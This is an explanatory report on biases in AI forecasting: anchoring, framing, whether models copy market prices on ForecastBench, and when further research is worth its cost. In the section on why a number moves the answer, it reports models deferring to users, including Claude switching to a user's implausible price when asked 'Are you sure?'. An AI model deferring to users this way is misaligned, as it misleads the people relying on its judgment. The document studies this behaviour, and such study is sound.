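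Unlike the anchoring index, the anchor factor is measured without changing the anchor and comparing the answers. A manager who can't work out the best order and settles for something moderate would get the same α as one who starts from the average. The average demand is also true and relevant information, so some of the failure may be poor calculation.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to forecasting, in which they saw 40 past values of a random series and predicted the next ones. Each value keeps a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average, plus a random shock. If the average is 100, the share is 0.5 and the latest value is 120, the best forecast is 110. A forecaster who believes the share is 0.8 will predict 116, which is too close to the latest value.

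GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the error psychologists call over-extrapolation, as people do, while the larger models in the same families came close to the true share. This error resembles anchoring on the latest number. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs and probability correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five correctly and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. These results suggest that size and progress helped at the time, but they are weaker evidence of how current models behave, because all of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

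### The same question in different words

Models can also be sensitive to framing, even with no anchor in the prompt. Jhang tested this with arithmetic questions written in two versions. In one version, for example, 60% of people belong to group A, which succeeds 40% of the time, and the rest belong to group B, which succeeds 55% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 55% = 46%. The other version gives the failure rates, 60% and 45%, and still asks for the chance of success.

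Four models without extended reasoning, including Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, gave answers that differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points between the two versions. The difference could come from a missed step in the arithmetic rather than any attitude towards failure. A model that averages the failure rates without subtracting the result from 100 will answer 54%, a gap of 8 points. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had no gap when it gave a single answer, even on unusual scales such as 0 to 13.

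The answer scale also affects accuracy. In another experiment, Jhang asked for answers to base-rate problems on a scale of 0 to 13 and converted them to percentages. The average error was 6.8 points higher than on a scale of 0 to 100.

Forecasts can be checked in a similar way. For example, the probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will not should add up to 100%. Jhang tested this with three outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur, and asked about each in a separate call. The three probabilities added up to 100.3% on average, but many individual sets must have been too high or too low, because rescaling each set to 100% reduced the average error from 8.4 to 7.0 points. When Jhang asked for all three at once and told the model to make them add up to 100%, the error was larger, at 8.7 points after rescaling.

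Another check uses the rule that two things can't be more likely together than either one is alone. In one of Jhang's questions, a man who keeps a notebook of bird sightings might drive a truck, or might drive a truck and also belong to a birdwatching club. Jhang subtracted the model's probability for the first statement from its probability for the second, which should never give a positive number. In gpt-6.1-sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the questions came in separate calls instead of one. Seeing related questions together apparently helps a model keep its answers consistent, although noise between calls could also explain the result.

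Other changes in presentation had little effect. Zhao and colleagues described the inventory task as either maximizing profit or limiting losses, and found no sign of the reversal in risk-taking that such wording can produce in people. When *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models five documents in full, changing which document came first had no detectable effect on nine of them.

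### Why a number moves the answer

A model's answer may follow an anchor for several reasons. A number in a text may make similar numbers more likely later in the text, whatever they refer to. The model may also defer to the user by going along with a number the user seems to want. Or it may reasonably infer that the number is informative, since people who mention a number usually have some reason for it.

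The association explanation fits the small models that Valencia-Clavijo tested, several of which were not trained to please users. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also finds the effect in a model's early layers, before most of its processing. This suggests association but doesn't establish it, because a model that used the number sensibly would also have to process it in those layers.

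Good evidence shows that models defer to users in conversations. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), users suggested a price and then challenged the model's recommendation by asking "Are you sure?" Claude often switched to the user's price, even when it was implausible, while ChatGPT revised more cautiously. The question adds no evidence about the right price, so a reasonable inference from the number alone wouldn't explain the change.

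*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* presents reasonable inference and bias as equally plausible explanations of its results. The anchor was the only information in the prompt about an invented quantity, so using it as the estimate is arguably rational.

To separate these explanations, an experiment must keep the number the same and change its source. If association causes the effect, the source label should make no difference. If the model reasons well, a random number should have no effect, and any other number should have more effect when its stated reliability is higher and less when the model knows more about the question. If the model is deferring, its answer should depend on who offers the number and how hard they press, even when that person has no better information than the model.

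Jhang ran the central part of this experiment. He gave a model 50 factual questions, each with an anchor that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and another said the same number came from a reliable reference source. Jhang cites AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, as the closest precedent. It also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, and it varies how they are introduced in the prompt.

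Jhang calculates the index from ratios because the quantities differ so much in size. If the true value is 600, the anchors are 400 and 900. A model that answers 600 after the low anchor and 660 after the high one has an index of ln(660/600) / ln(900/400) = 0.12.

For random numbers, the average index was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model that ran without reasoning, and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, and the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. Reasonable inference can't explain Qwen's shift, because the prompt had identified the number as irrelevant. For gpt-oss-120b, the estimates differed by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

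The comparison between random and reliable sources was less decisive. The models did not respond to it uniformly, and a strong model may have learned the answers to the questions in training. As Jhang points out, such a model may reasonably ignore a reliable source that is off by a factor of 1.5. The same design would be more informative with forecasting questions, because no model can have learned their answers in training.

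A second experiment by Jhang avoids that problem by using everyday decisions with no factual answer. Each prompt described a person facing two options, and the model gave the probability that one of them was better for that person. Different versions described one option as a status quo set by chance, a default preselected by chance, or the choice of an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances. The random labels had no confirmed effect in any of the models with planned tests, but the adviser's recommendation moved the average answer by more than 5 points in all six setups, including Qwen's. So the models do distinguish an informed source from a random one, at least when the source supplies a recommendation in words. But the adviser was also more authoritative, so deference could account for part of the effect.

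The effect of a number can also be hard to separate from the effect of the words around it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had eight models grade texts, and seven gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier score. Scores were generally even lower with these details than with a prompt that only framed the task as a revision, but the two prompts differed in more than the number, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop the number caused.

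### Changing the prompt

Researchers have tried many ways of warning or guiding the model in the prompt. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that reasoning helped most, but none of its remedies removed anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found no benefit from more reasoning. Anchoring fell on all five of its questions when models were told to restate the anchor before answering, but the reduction was small and not statistically significant, and anchoring increased in one model.

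Telling a model to ignore the information is less promising. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, stronger GPT models kept anchoring despite instructions to ignore the number. Jhang's own experiment on hindsight suggests that such instructions can also make models overcorrect. The prompt revealed how a situation had turned out and asked the model to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. On average, gpt-6.1-sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the actual outcome a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing it. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points. Jhang does not identify the cause. If a model treats a market price the same way, telling it to ignore the price would not produce the forecast it would have made without seeing it.

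Bini and colleagues asked models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximize expected utility. This made their answers only modestly more rational, and adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

Another idea is to ask for several estimates and average them. Jhang asked for five, each with a weight. This lowered Qwen's index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. A later experiment compared four prompts on problems with exact answers, using the same four models as the 9.2-point framing result. The figures are averages in percentage points:

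| Prompt | Error on base-rate problems | Error on success/failure problems | Gap between success and failure wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic step by step, then an answer | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Working through the arithmetic almost eliminated both the errors and the framing gap, which supports the view that calculation mistakes caused the gap. Asking for several estimates helped with framing but made the base-rate answers worse, and asking for weighted estimates gave worse results throughout than asking for unweighted ones. Weighted estimates did improve on direct answers to the success/failure problems, but most of that improvement came from one model, Gemma. No formula gives the right answer to a forecast about a strike or an election, so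 step-by-step arithmetic can't be expected to work as well there.

Jhang also tested a prompt that looks much more like advice for forecasters. It told the model to write down a prior, then the shift that the evidence justified, then a final estimate, and not to simply copy a percentage from the text. On base-rate problems told as stories, the average error of Nemotron 3.5 Super, a large Nvidia model running without reasoning, fell from 24.1 points to 16.7. The error of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 15.7 points to 25.4. On the success/failure problems, GPT-4o mini's gap between the two wordings grew from 13 points to 33.

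## Do AI forecasters copy the market price they are shown?

Most of the anchors in the prompt experiments were arbitrary or deliberately wrong. ForecastBench can provide a much better anchor, the crowd's probability, for the half of its questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A model that repeated this number would have an anchoring index of 1, meaning complete anchoring, and would also outscore most of the systems on the leaderboard.

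### The price in the prompt

For *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute builds each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, to leave time to survey people. It records the crowd forecast on that day, called the freeze value. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, so the price they see is more than a week old. Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 questions about data series, which have no crowd forecast.

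On the market questions that people also answered in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when the market price (the "freeze value") was added to the same prompt. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.074. But this comparison partly rewarded closeness to the market, because ForecastBench scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the latest crowd forecast.

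*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), published under a pseudonym, avoids this problem by using only resolved questions. It analyses 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. The institute behind ForecastBench runs its own baseline models, which have no search tools, twice on identical questions, once with the market price and once without. This gave Dominus 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. On a scale where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% earns 50, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs.

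Without the market price, these models did hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it, they did far better, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

### How to score a copier

The scale is the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. For example, a constant forecast of 50% scores (1 − √0.25) × 100 = 50.

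ForecastBench also has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, some harder than others. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error. If the price is 80%, the forecaster says 90%, and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.1² − 0.2² = −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

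ForecastBench averages these differences, adds back the market's average Brier score over the whole question pool (*C*), and converts the result to the index. On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.076935. The superforecasters' average difference was −0.0173, so their index was (1 − √(0.076935 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6.

Someone who copied the due-date price would have an average difference of zero, and so an index of (1 − √*C*) × 100 = 72.26. But the price in the prompt is ten days older, so no forecaster could copy the due-date price from it. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer one. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to *C* lowers the index to 70.93, the score for copying the price that forecasters saw.

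| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's leading system | 76.6 |

These scores are only comparable on the same date, because *C* changes as questions resolve. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts from July 2024 had not changed. The market had done worse on the newer questions, which raised *C* by 37%. Over the same period, the score for copying the due-date price fell from 76.31 to 72.26.

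The choice of questions matters in the same way. Murphy tested the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), an agent that searches the web, on 200 market questions. Copying the market price on those questions scored 81.5, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.034. Dominus's figure of 70.93 corresponds to 0.085. The market was much more accurate on Murphy's questions, so a system that scored 80 on them would have done worse than one that copied the price.

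### Too little weight on the price

Dominus tested 527 forecasters that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none were significantly more accurate.

Dominus describes these 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses the due-date price, which is newer than the one shown and harder to beat. The public leaderboard allows a fairer comparison, though it lacks a significance test for each entry. Of its 273 entries, 204 (75%) scored no better than a copy of the older price. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so some of these systems may never have received a price.

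The institute's baseline models did receive the market price, and they still scored worse than they would have by copying it. On average, moving away from the price made their forecasts less accurate, so anchoring on it more would have helped.

An index of 68.1 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.102, which is substantially worse than the 0.085 for copying. If the price is exactly the right probability, moving away from it adds the square of the move to the expected Brier score. The gap of 0.017 therefore equals the expected loss from moving an accurate price by 13 percentage points on every question. Such large changes are not justified for a model whose own estimates barely beat 50%.

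Agents that search can have the same problem. Murphy gave a plain version of the agent the price and up to ten steps of research. On the 200 market questions, it scored 78.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.1 with Gemini 3 Flash and 80.4 with GPT-5.4, all below the 81.5 for copying the price. When the agent also kept a written running estimate, both Gemini versions beat copying, but the GPT version did not. The Gemini 3.1 Pro version that Murphy compared with outside systems scored 2.3 points above copying. Two of the outside systems, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, scored 1.9 and 0.6 points below copying on the questions they had answered. None of these three differences was statistically significant. With only 200 questions, the study could easily miss a real advantage of that size, but its results give little evidence that research improved on the price.

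The market price also gave the agent much of what it needed to make a forecast. Murphy calls it "the most powerful single input for market questions", and forecasts made with it needed less correction afterwards. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, a statistical adjustment for over- and underconfidence raised the overall score by 1.8 points when the agent had no price and by 1.0 when it did.

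An agent that copies the market price is still not a useful forecaster, because people who consult it can usually look up the price themselves, and many want a forecast because no market covers their question. The results are also averages, and a system can give the price too little weight on most questions but too much on the few where the market is badly wrong.

### Caution near 0% and 100%

Many of the unhelpful departures from the market price seem to come from caution. In half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Dominus found that, relative to the market, the average forecaster did worst when the price was near 0% or 100% and best when it was near 50%.

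Simple hedging would produce this pattern even without any insight into uncertain questions. Suppose a forecaster with no information of its own always moves the price a fifth of the way towards 50%. A price of 98% becomes about 88%, while 55% becomes 54%, so the forecaster loses a lot of accuracy on near-certain questions and almost none on uncertain ones. Among the 90 forecasters that either beat the market or could not be distinguished from it, the difference between the two kinds of question was much smaller, at 0.013 in Brier score compared with 0.035 for all forecasters.

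*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) shows the hedging more directly. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes events from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news articles and current prices. The models' forecasts generally followed the prices but were less extreme. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a forecast near 100%, even when the market price was close to that. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price, and Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally gave forecasts slightly above prices between 50% and 60%.

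The comparison covers only markets that resolved Yes, which makes caution look worse than it is. If the market price is 95% and the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 85% is more accurate than the price, but the sample excludes such cases. A model biased towards No on every question would also look cautious in this sample. Yang and colleagues attribute the caution to the news articles, but their plots don't compare forecasts made with and without news, so it could equally come from how developers trained the models.

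Models compare better with the market on Prophet Arena than on ForecastBench. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout, the most hesitant of the five models that Yang and colleagues examined closely, was also the least accurate, with 0.219. Several models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market did better closer to the outcome, apparently because traders react faster to late news. An agent should therefore give the price more weight as the deadline approaches, at least on events like these, three quarters of which were about sports.

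Yang and colleagues also varied the information provided on a sample of 100 events. Forecasts were best with both prices and news, and worst with neither. Forecasts made with prices alone were almost as good as those made with both, but their quality varied more. In the 2024 ForecastBench tests, by contrast, adding news to the price worsened GPT-4o's market score from 0.069 to 0.084 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.078 to 0.101. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, because ForecastBench scored unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, so a justified departure from the price could count as an error.

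### The dispute over the 0.994 correlation

The institute itself raised the issue of copying in October 2025. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger tried to explain why GPT-4.5 still led all other models on market questions, although several newer ones had joined the benchmark. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The three researchers concluded that this tactic "works but reveals little about underlying capabilities", and pointed readers to a separate leaderboard for models that receive no price.

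In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute called this significant because market questions often need judgment about one-off events, whereas questions about data series suit a model that can look up a lot of data. Eight days later, Good Judgment questioned whether the leading systems forecast independently, partly because of the 0.994 correlation, which the institute had not mentioned in its announcement. The question is fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts.

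The correlation is weak evidence about the systems now in dispute because it concerns one model from February 2025 that had no search tools. Cassi's system searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. Murphy lists an earlier Cassi entry among the systems that put the crowd's forecast in their prompts, so the price was probably an input to this system too, but that doesn't show how much the system relied on it.

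A high correlation with the market price doesn't establish copying. Two good forecasters who work separately will agree on most questions, especially when half of the questions are nearly settled. Correlation also misses some differences. A forecaster who always answers 10% plus 0.8 times the price has a correlation of exactly 1 with the market, but answers 11.6% when the price is 2%. GPT-4.5's exact matches with the crowd's number are better evidence of copying, because a model without search tools is unlikely to arrive at that number so often by itself.

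Dominus extended the comparison to other systems. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 correlated above 0.95 with the market, and nine of those correlated above 0.99. An anonymous entry, red-lizard, came within half a point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus does not call this copying, because the system could have used the price in the prompt, looked up a live price before submitting, or reached a similar number through research.

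The copying score answers Good Judgment's question better than the correlation does. Cassi's system scored 76.6. It would have scored about 71 by only repeating the price it was shown, and about 72 by looking up the newest price. Its average advantage over the due-date price was 0.022 in Brier score (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), so something besides copying that price probably contributed. It may have used prices from a better market. Some of the questions come from Manifold, where people trade with play money, and a system could improve on Manifold's price by finding the same event on Polymarket.

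The advantage might also be luck. Dominus estimates that, among the 90 forecasters that were not clearly worse than the market, chance alone would make about two look significantly better, and two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked so high on largely the same questions.

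### What the superforecasters saw

The superforecasters also had the market price, since all 90 market questions in their set came with a freeze value. Some forecasters mentioned it in their explanations. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a crowd that was more confident. Good Judgment's objection about copying therefore can't be based on access to the price.

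Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", but Karger and colleagues describe somewhat better conditions. The 39 superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through, a group stage let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. They had several days to improve on a price that was current when they started. AI teams had one day and an outdated price, though a system with search tools could look up a newer one.

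On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the due-date price scored 0.100. This is the best available example of forecasters improving on a good number they were given. But it covers only one round, and the same few weeks of news affected many of the questions. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

As further evidence, Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared interest-rate forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards. It reports that the AI did about as well as the market, and that the AI's explanations named Polymarket and a tool that tracks futures prices as its starting points. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot hold steady when traders overreact, because "it will move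 when the market moves".

Its own example only partly fits. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it converged with the others. The AI would have been more accurate if it had copied the market more closely. In this respect it behaved more like the hesitant models in Prophet Arena. A few rate decisions also can't show whether every AI system that consults market prices has the same weakness.

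### Does the price displace the model's own knowledge?

Showing a model the market price could make it more accurate but also cause it to leave useful information out of its forecasts. To detect this, researchers need to measure what information a forecast adds beyond the price, not just how accurate it is.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, attempted this with ForecastBench data. The group builds forecasting systems and isn't well known, so its results need more caution than the institute's. It compared 46 matched pairs from the July 2024 round. Each pair used the same model and prompt, once with the market price and once without. In all 17 model families, supplying the price moved forecasts closer to it, by a median of 7.7 percentage points, and improved the Brier score. This comparison shows that the price changes models' forecasts,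 which a correlation can't show.

The group then fitted a statistical model that predicted outcomes from the price alone, added the AI's forecast as a second input, and measured how much the fit improved. If seeing the price made an AI model discard useful knowledge, this improvement should shrink when the prompt includes the price. It did not shrink, but it was close to zero in both conditions, at 0.0008 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) without the price and 0.0028 with it, so these AI models had almost no useful knowledge beyond the price to discard.

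Newer models also added little information to the market price. Across 25 rounds up to May 2026, their average contribution was about 0.001 nats after a correction for small samples, and it did not grow as models improved. Superforecasters contributed 0.09 nats. Combining the price with a superforecaster's estimate raised the probability given to the actual outcome by roughly a tenth, while adding an AI's estimate raised it by about a thousandth.

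The human figure comes from 23 people in the one round described above. Vaticinus gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus gives 0.100. Vaticinus apparently used the older price from the prompt, which would explain much of the difference. If so, the superforecasters' lead over the price they saw was larger than Dominus's figures suggest.

Most of the models in this analysis could not do their own research, so it provides only limited evidence about forecasting agents. Outside teams' systems, many of which do search, contributed slightly more, at 0.004 nats, but this advantage almost disappeared when Vaticinus removed the best round. Averaging over many systems could also hide one or two whose forecasts contain information missing from the market price.

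### Prices that agents find for themselves

An AI forecaster can still copy human forecasts when the market price is removed from its prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can find these forecasts in its training data or search results. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons in public. A model that finds such a page can match the human crowd by repeating its forecast.

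Bastani and colleagues pointed out that a system with search tools can do better than copying the freeze value, because it can look up the current price and copy that instead. They expected that more capable models might start doing this without being told to, which would make the leaderboards with and without prices less distinct.

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure a system's advantage over the crowd. Designers could then show every system the market price, which human forecasters already see, and reward only improvements on it. ForecastBench's market score now measures this advantage by subtracting the market's error, but subtraction alone doesn't stop copiers from ranking high. Vaticinus points out that when all forecasters answer the same questions, subtraction changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Readers can tell who improved on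 the price only if the leaderboard also shows where a copier would rank, as Dominus recommends.

Experiments on anchoring face a similar problem, because agents in the group that isn't given the market price may find it while searching. The difference between the groups would then understate the price's effect. Murphy's agent cannot open pages on polymarket.com and similar sites, a restriction meant to stop it from looking up outcomes. News articles can still quote the odds, so an experimenter would also have to check the search traces for prices.

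## How much does research improve a forecast, and when is it right to stop?

Repeating a market price costs almost nothing. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost of a fully researched forecast at about $1 with a frontier model, and above $3 with the newest models at maximum effort. An agent that starts with a good estimate therefore has a reason to research less. Whether it should do so depends on how much the research would improve the forecast, and in simple cases the answer can be calculated exactly.

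### What a search is worth

A forecaster is calibrated if events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time, and so on for other forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster answers *p*, the event happens with probability *p*. The Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). At 30%, that is 0.21.

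Research will move the forecast from *p* to a new value, *q*, which is still unknown. The average of the possible values of *q* must be *p*, because a forecaster who expects to raise the forecast should already have raised it. The expected score after the research is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of *q*. So the research improves the expected score by that variance, which is the average squared distance between the new forecast and the old one.

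Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by June, and the forecaster is at 30%. With probability 1/4, a search will turn up plans for a no-confidence vote and raise the forecast to 60%. With probability 3/4, it will find none and lower the forecast to 20%. The average forecast after the search is still 30%, but its variance is 1/4 × 0.3² + 3/4 × 0.1² = 0.03, so the search lowers the expected score from 0.21 to 0.18.

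Research has value even when the forecaster doesn't expect it to change the forecast on average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies when an agent should escalate a task, compares this to a stock option. The best guess of tomorrow's share price may be today's price, but an option on the share is still worth something because its owner can respond to how the price moves.

The formula also sets a maximum for the gain from research. Settling the question completely would gain *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 30% but only 0.02 at 2%, so research on near-certain questions can improve the Brier score only slightly. FutureSearch points out that the score hardly changes between a forecast of 3% and one of 0.3%, although the odds differ tenfold. But someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster might pay a lot to know which is right.

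### When the starting number is already good

Now suppose the 30% is a market price, and the traders have already read everything the agent would find. The price then already reflects plans for a no-confidence vote, so reading about them should not move the forecast. Since the agent should end at 30% whatever it reads, the variance is zero, the research is worth nothing, and the agent is right to stop immediately.

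If the 30% is a user's guess, research can still improve the expected score by the full 0.03, and it may improve it by more because guesses are often badly calibrated. Accepting a bad guess, like moving away from an accurate market price, adds the squared distance from the justified probability to the expected score. If the user had suggested 70% when the evidence so far justified 30%, an agent that accepted the guess would have an expected score of 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. Research that led it to 60% or 20%, as before, would lower that to 0.18.

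Many estimates fall between these two cases. ForecastBench's ten-day-old market price, for example, gives an agent little reason to look for older news but good reason to check the last ten days. If the market is thinly traded, though, its price may not reflect much older public information either.

An agent is allocating its research well if it searches less when given a price from a busy market but does its usual amount of research when given a guess. The cut is a fault only if it is equally large in both cases, because the agent is then ignoring the quality of the estimate. Researchers who supply a number and count searches can tell these behaviors apart only if they also vary the number's source.

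### When another search is worth its cost

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reduces the stopping decision to a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain the prize. The agent can guess, or open a box to check first, but each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount, say 0.9. The best policy is to guess once a box's probability is higher than the discount, and otherwise to check the most likely box. With two boxes at 70% and 30%, an immediate guess earns 0.7 on average, while one check reveals where the prize is and earns 0.9. Even small language models could handle this game, but in two more realistic tasks, models struggled without help to judge whether gathering more information was worthwhile.

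An agent that looks only one search ahead can stop too early. In the resignation example, the first search might reveal only that the minister's party is about to meet, which leaves the forecast at 30%. A second search, for the meeting's agenda, might then move it to 60% or 20%. The two searches together are worth 0.03, but the first seems worthless by itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* uses the term "option value of continuing" for the value that an agent misses by looking only one search ahead.

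It is hard to know in advance how much a search will help. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, measured the benefit of further search on factual questions by saving an agent's state and continuing from it several times, both with and without more searching. When asked where the poet Leonard Nathan was born, for instance, the agent was right in one of four runs without further search and in all four with it.

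Across 1,632 questions, search raised the chance of a correct answer by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points after correcting for random differences between runs. Ning and colleagues tried several methods of predicting the gain, but these explained less than 2% of the variation, even with 1,100 questions to learn from. The methods could predict which questions were hard, but not which ones search would help with.

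On a separate set of 400 questions, search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% but also raised token use from about 1,070 to 6,830 per question. If a thousand tokens are worth half a percentage point of accuracy, the extra tokens offset 2.9 of the 4.2 points gained. These questions already have written answers, so the figures may not carry over to forecasts. A forecasting agent that is given an estimate can use the estimate's source to help decide when to stop researching.

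### Forecasts with and without search

The most detailed comparison comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested two search services, each in two ways. In the fixed version, the model wrote three queries, received the results and made its forecast. In the agentic version, it chose its own queries and could follow up on what it found. These are the Brier scores on ForecastBench questions:

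| Search service | Fixed queries | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | – |
| Service B | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| Service A | 0.117 | 0.114 |

The best setup gained 0.009 over no search, while the weakest gained only 0.001. Both the search service and the freedom to follow up made a difference, so a study that used a weak version of each could easily have missed the effect. This could explain why Karger and colleagues found no benefit from adding news in their 2024 tests on ForecastBench, and why Schoenegger and colleagues found none from internet access.

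Alur and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is that the earlier forecasters often had the market price in the prompt, and the price already summarizes the news. They tested this on the 76 questions that came from markets:

| | No search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone closes about 42% of the gap between no search and agentic search. But search still improved the score by 0.028 (lower is better) when the agent had the price, almost as much as the 0.031 it improved it without the price. If the price had already reflected what the agent found, this improvement should have nearly disappeared. Part of the 0.028 made up for the agent's poor use of the price, since copying the price would have scored 0.096, better than the agent did with the price and no search. Research still beat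 copying the price by 0.021, so the traders had apparently missed something, although 76 questions is a small sample.

Research had less to add on busier markets. On 322 of them, with five forecast dates each, the agent was less accurate than the market, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111. The best mixture of the two gave the agent's forecast a weight of 33% (95% interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106, so the agent's research added a little that the price lacked. Vaticinus found that models that mostly couldn't search added less.

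### Live questions and leaked answers

Search made a far larger difference on live questions. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their agent on markets that were still open. On the 64 that had closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the agent without search must often have been confidently wrong.

The age of the model's training data probably explains much of the difference from the ForecastBench result. The best off-the-shelf model in the team's tests was o3, which has a knowledge cutoff of 31 May 2024, according to OpenAI. The ForecastBench questions date from that summer, when a model with that cutoff would have been only about two months behind the news. By August 2025 it was more than a year behind. Markets that close within days also tend to depend on very recent events. So the value of search depends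 on how much has happened since the model's training, and the large live effect shouldn't be read as typical of long-range questions or newly trained models.

The live test also avoids a problem with past questions, where a search may return the answer. A search engine can filter pages by date, but a match preview published before the game may have been updated with the final score. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) measured how often this happens by running searches on 150 open prediction-market questions every two days, saving the results, and repeating the same queries after the markets had settled. Despite date filters, the new results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

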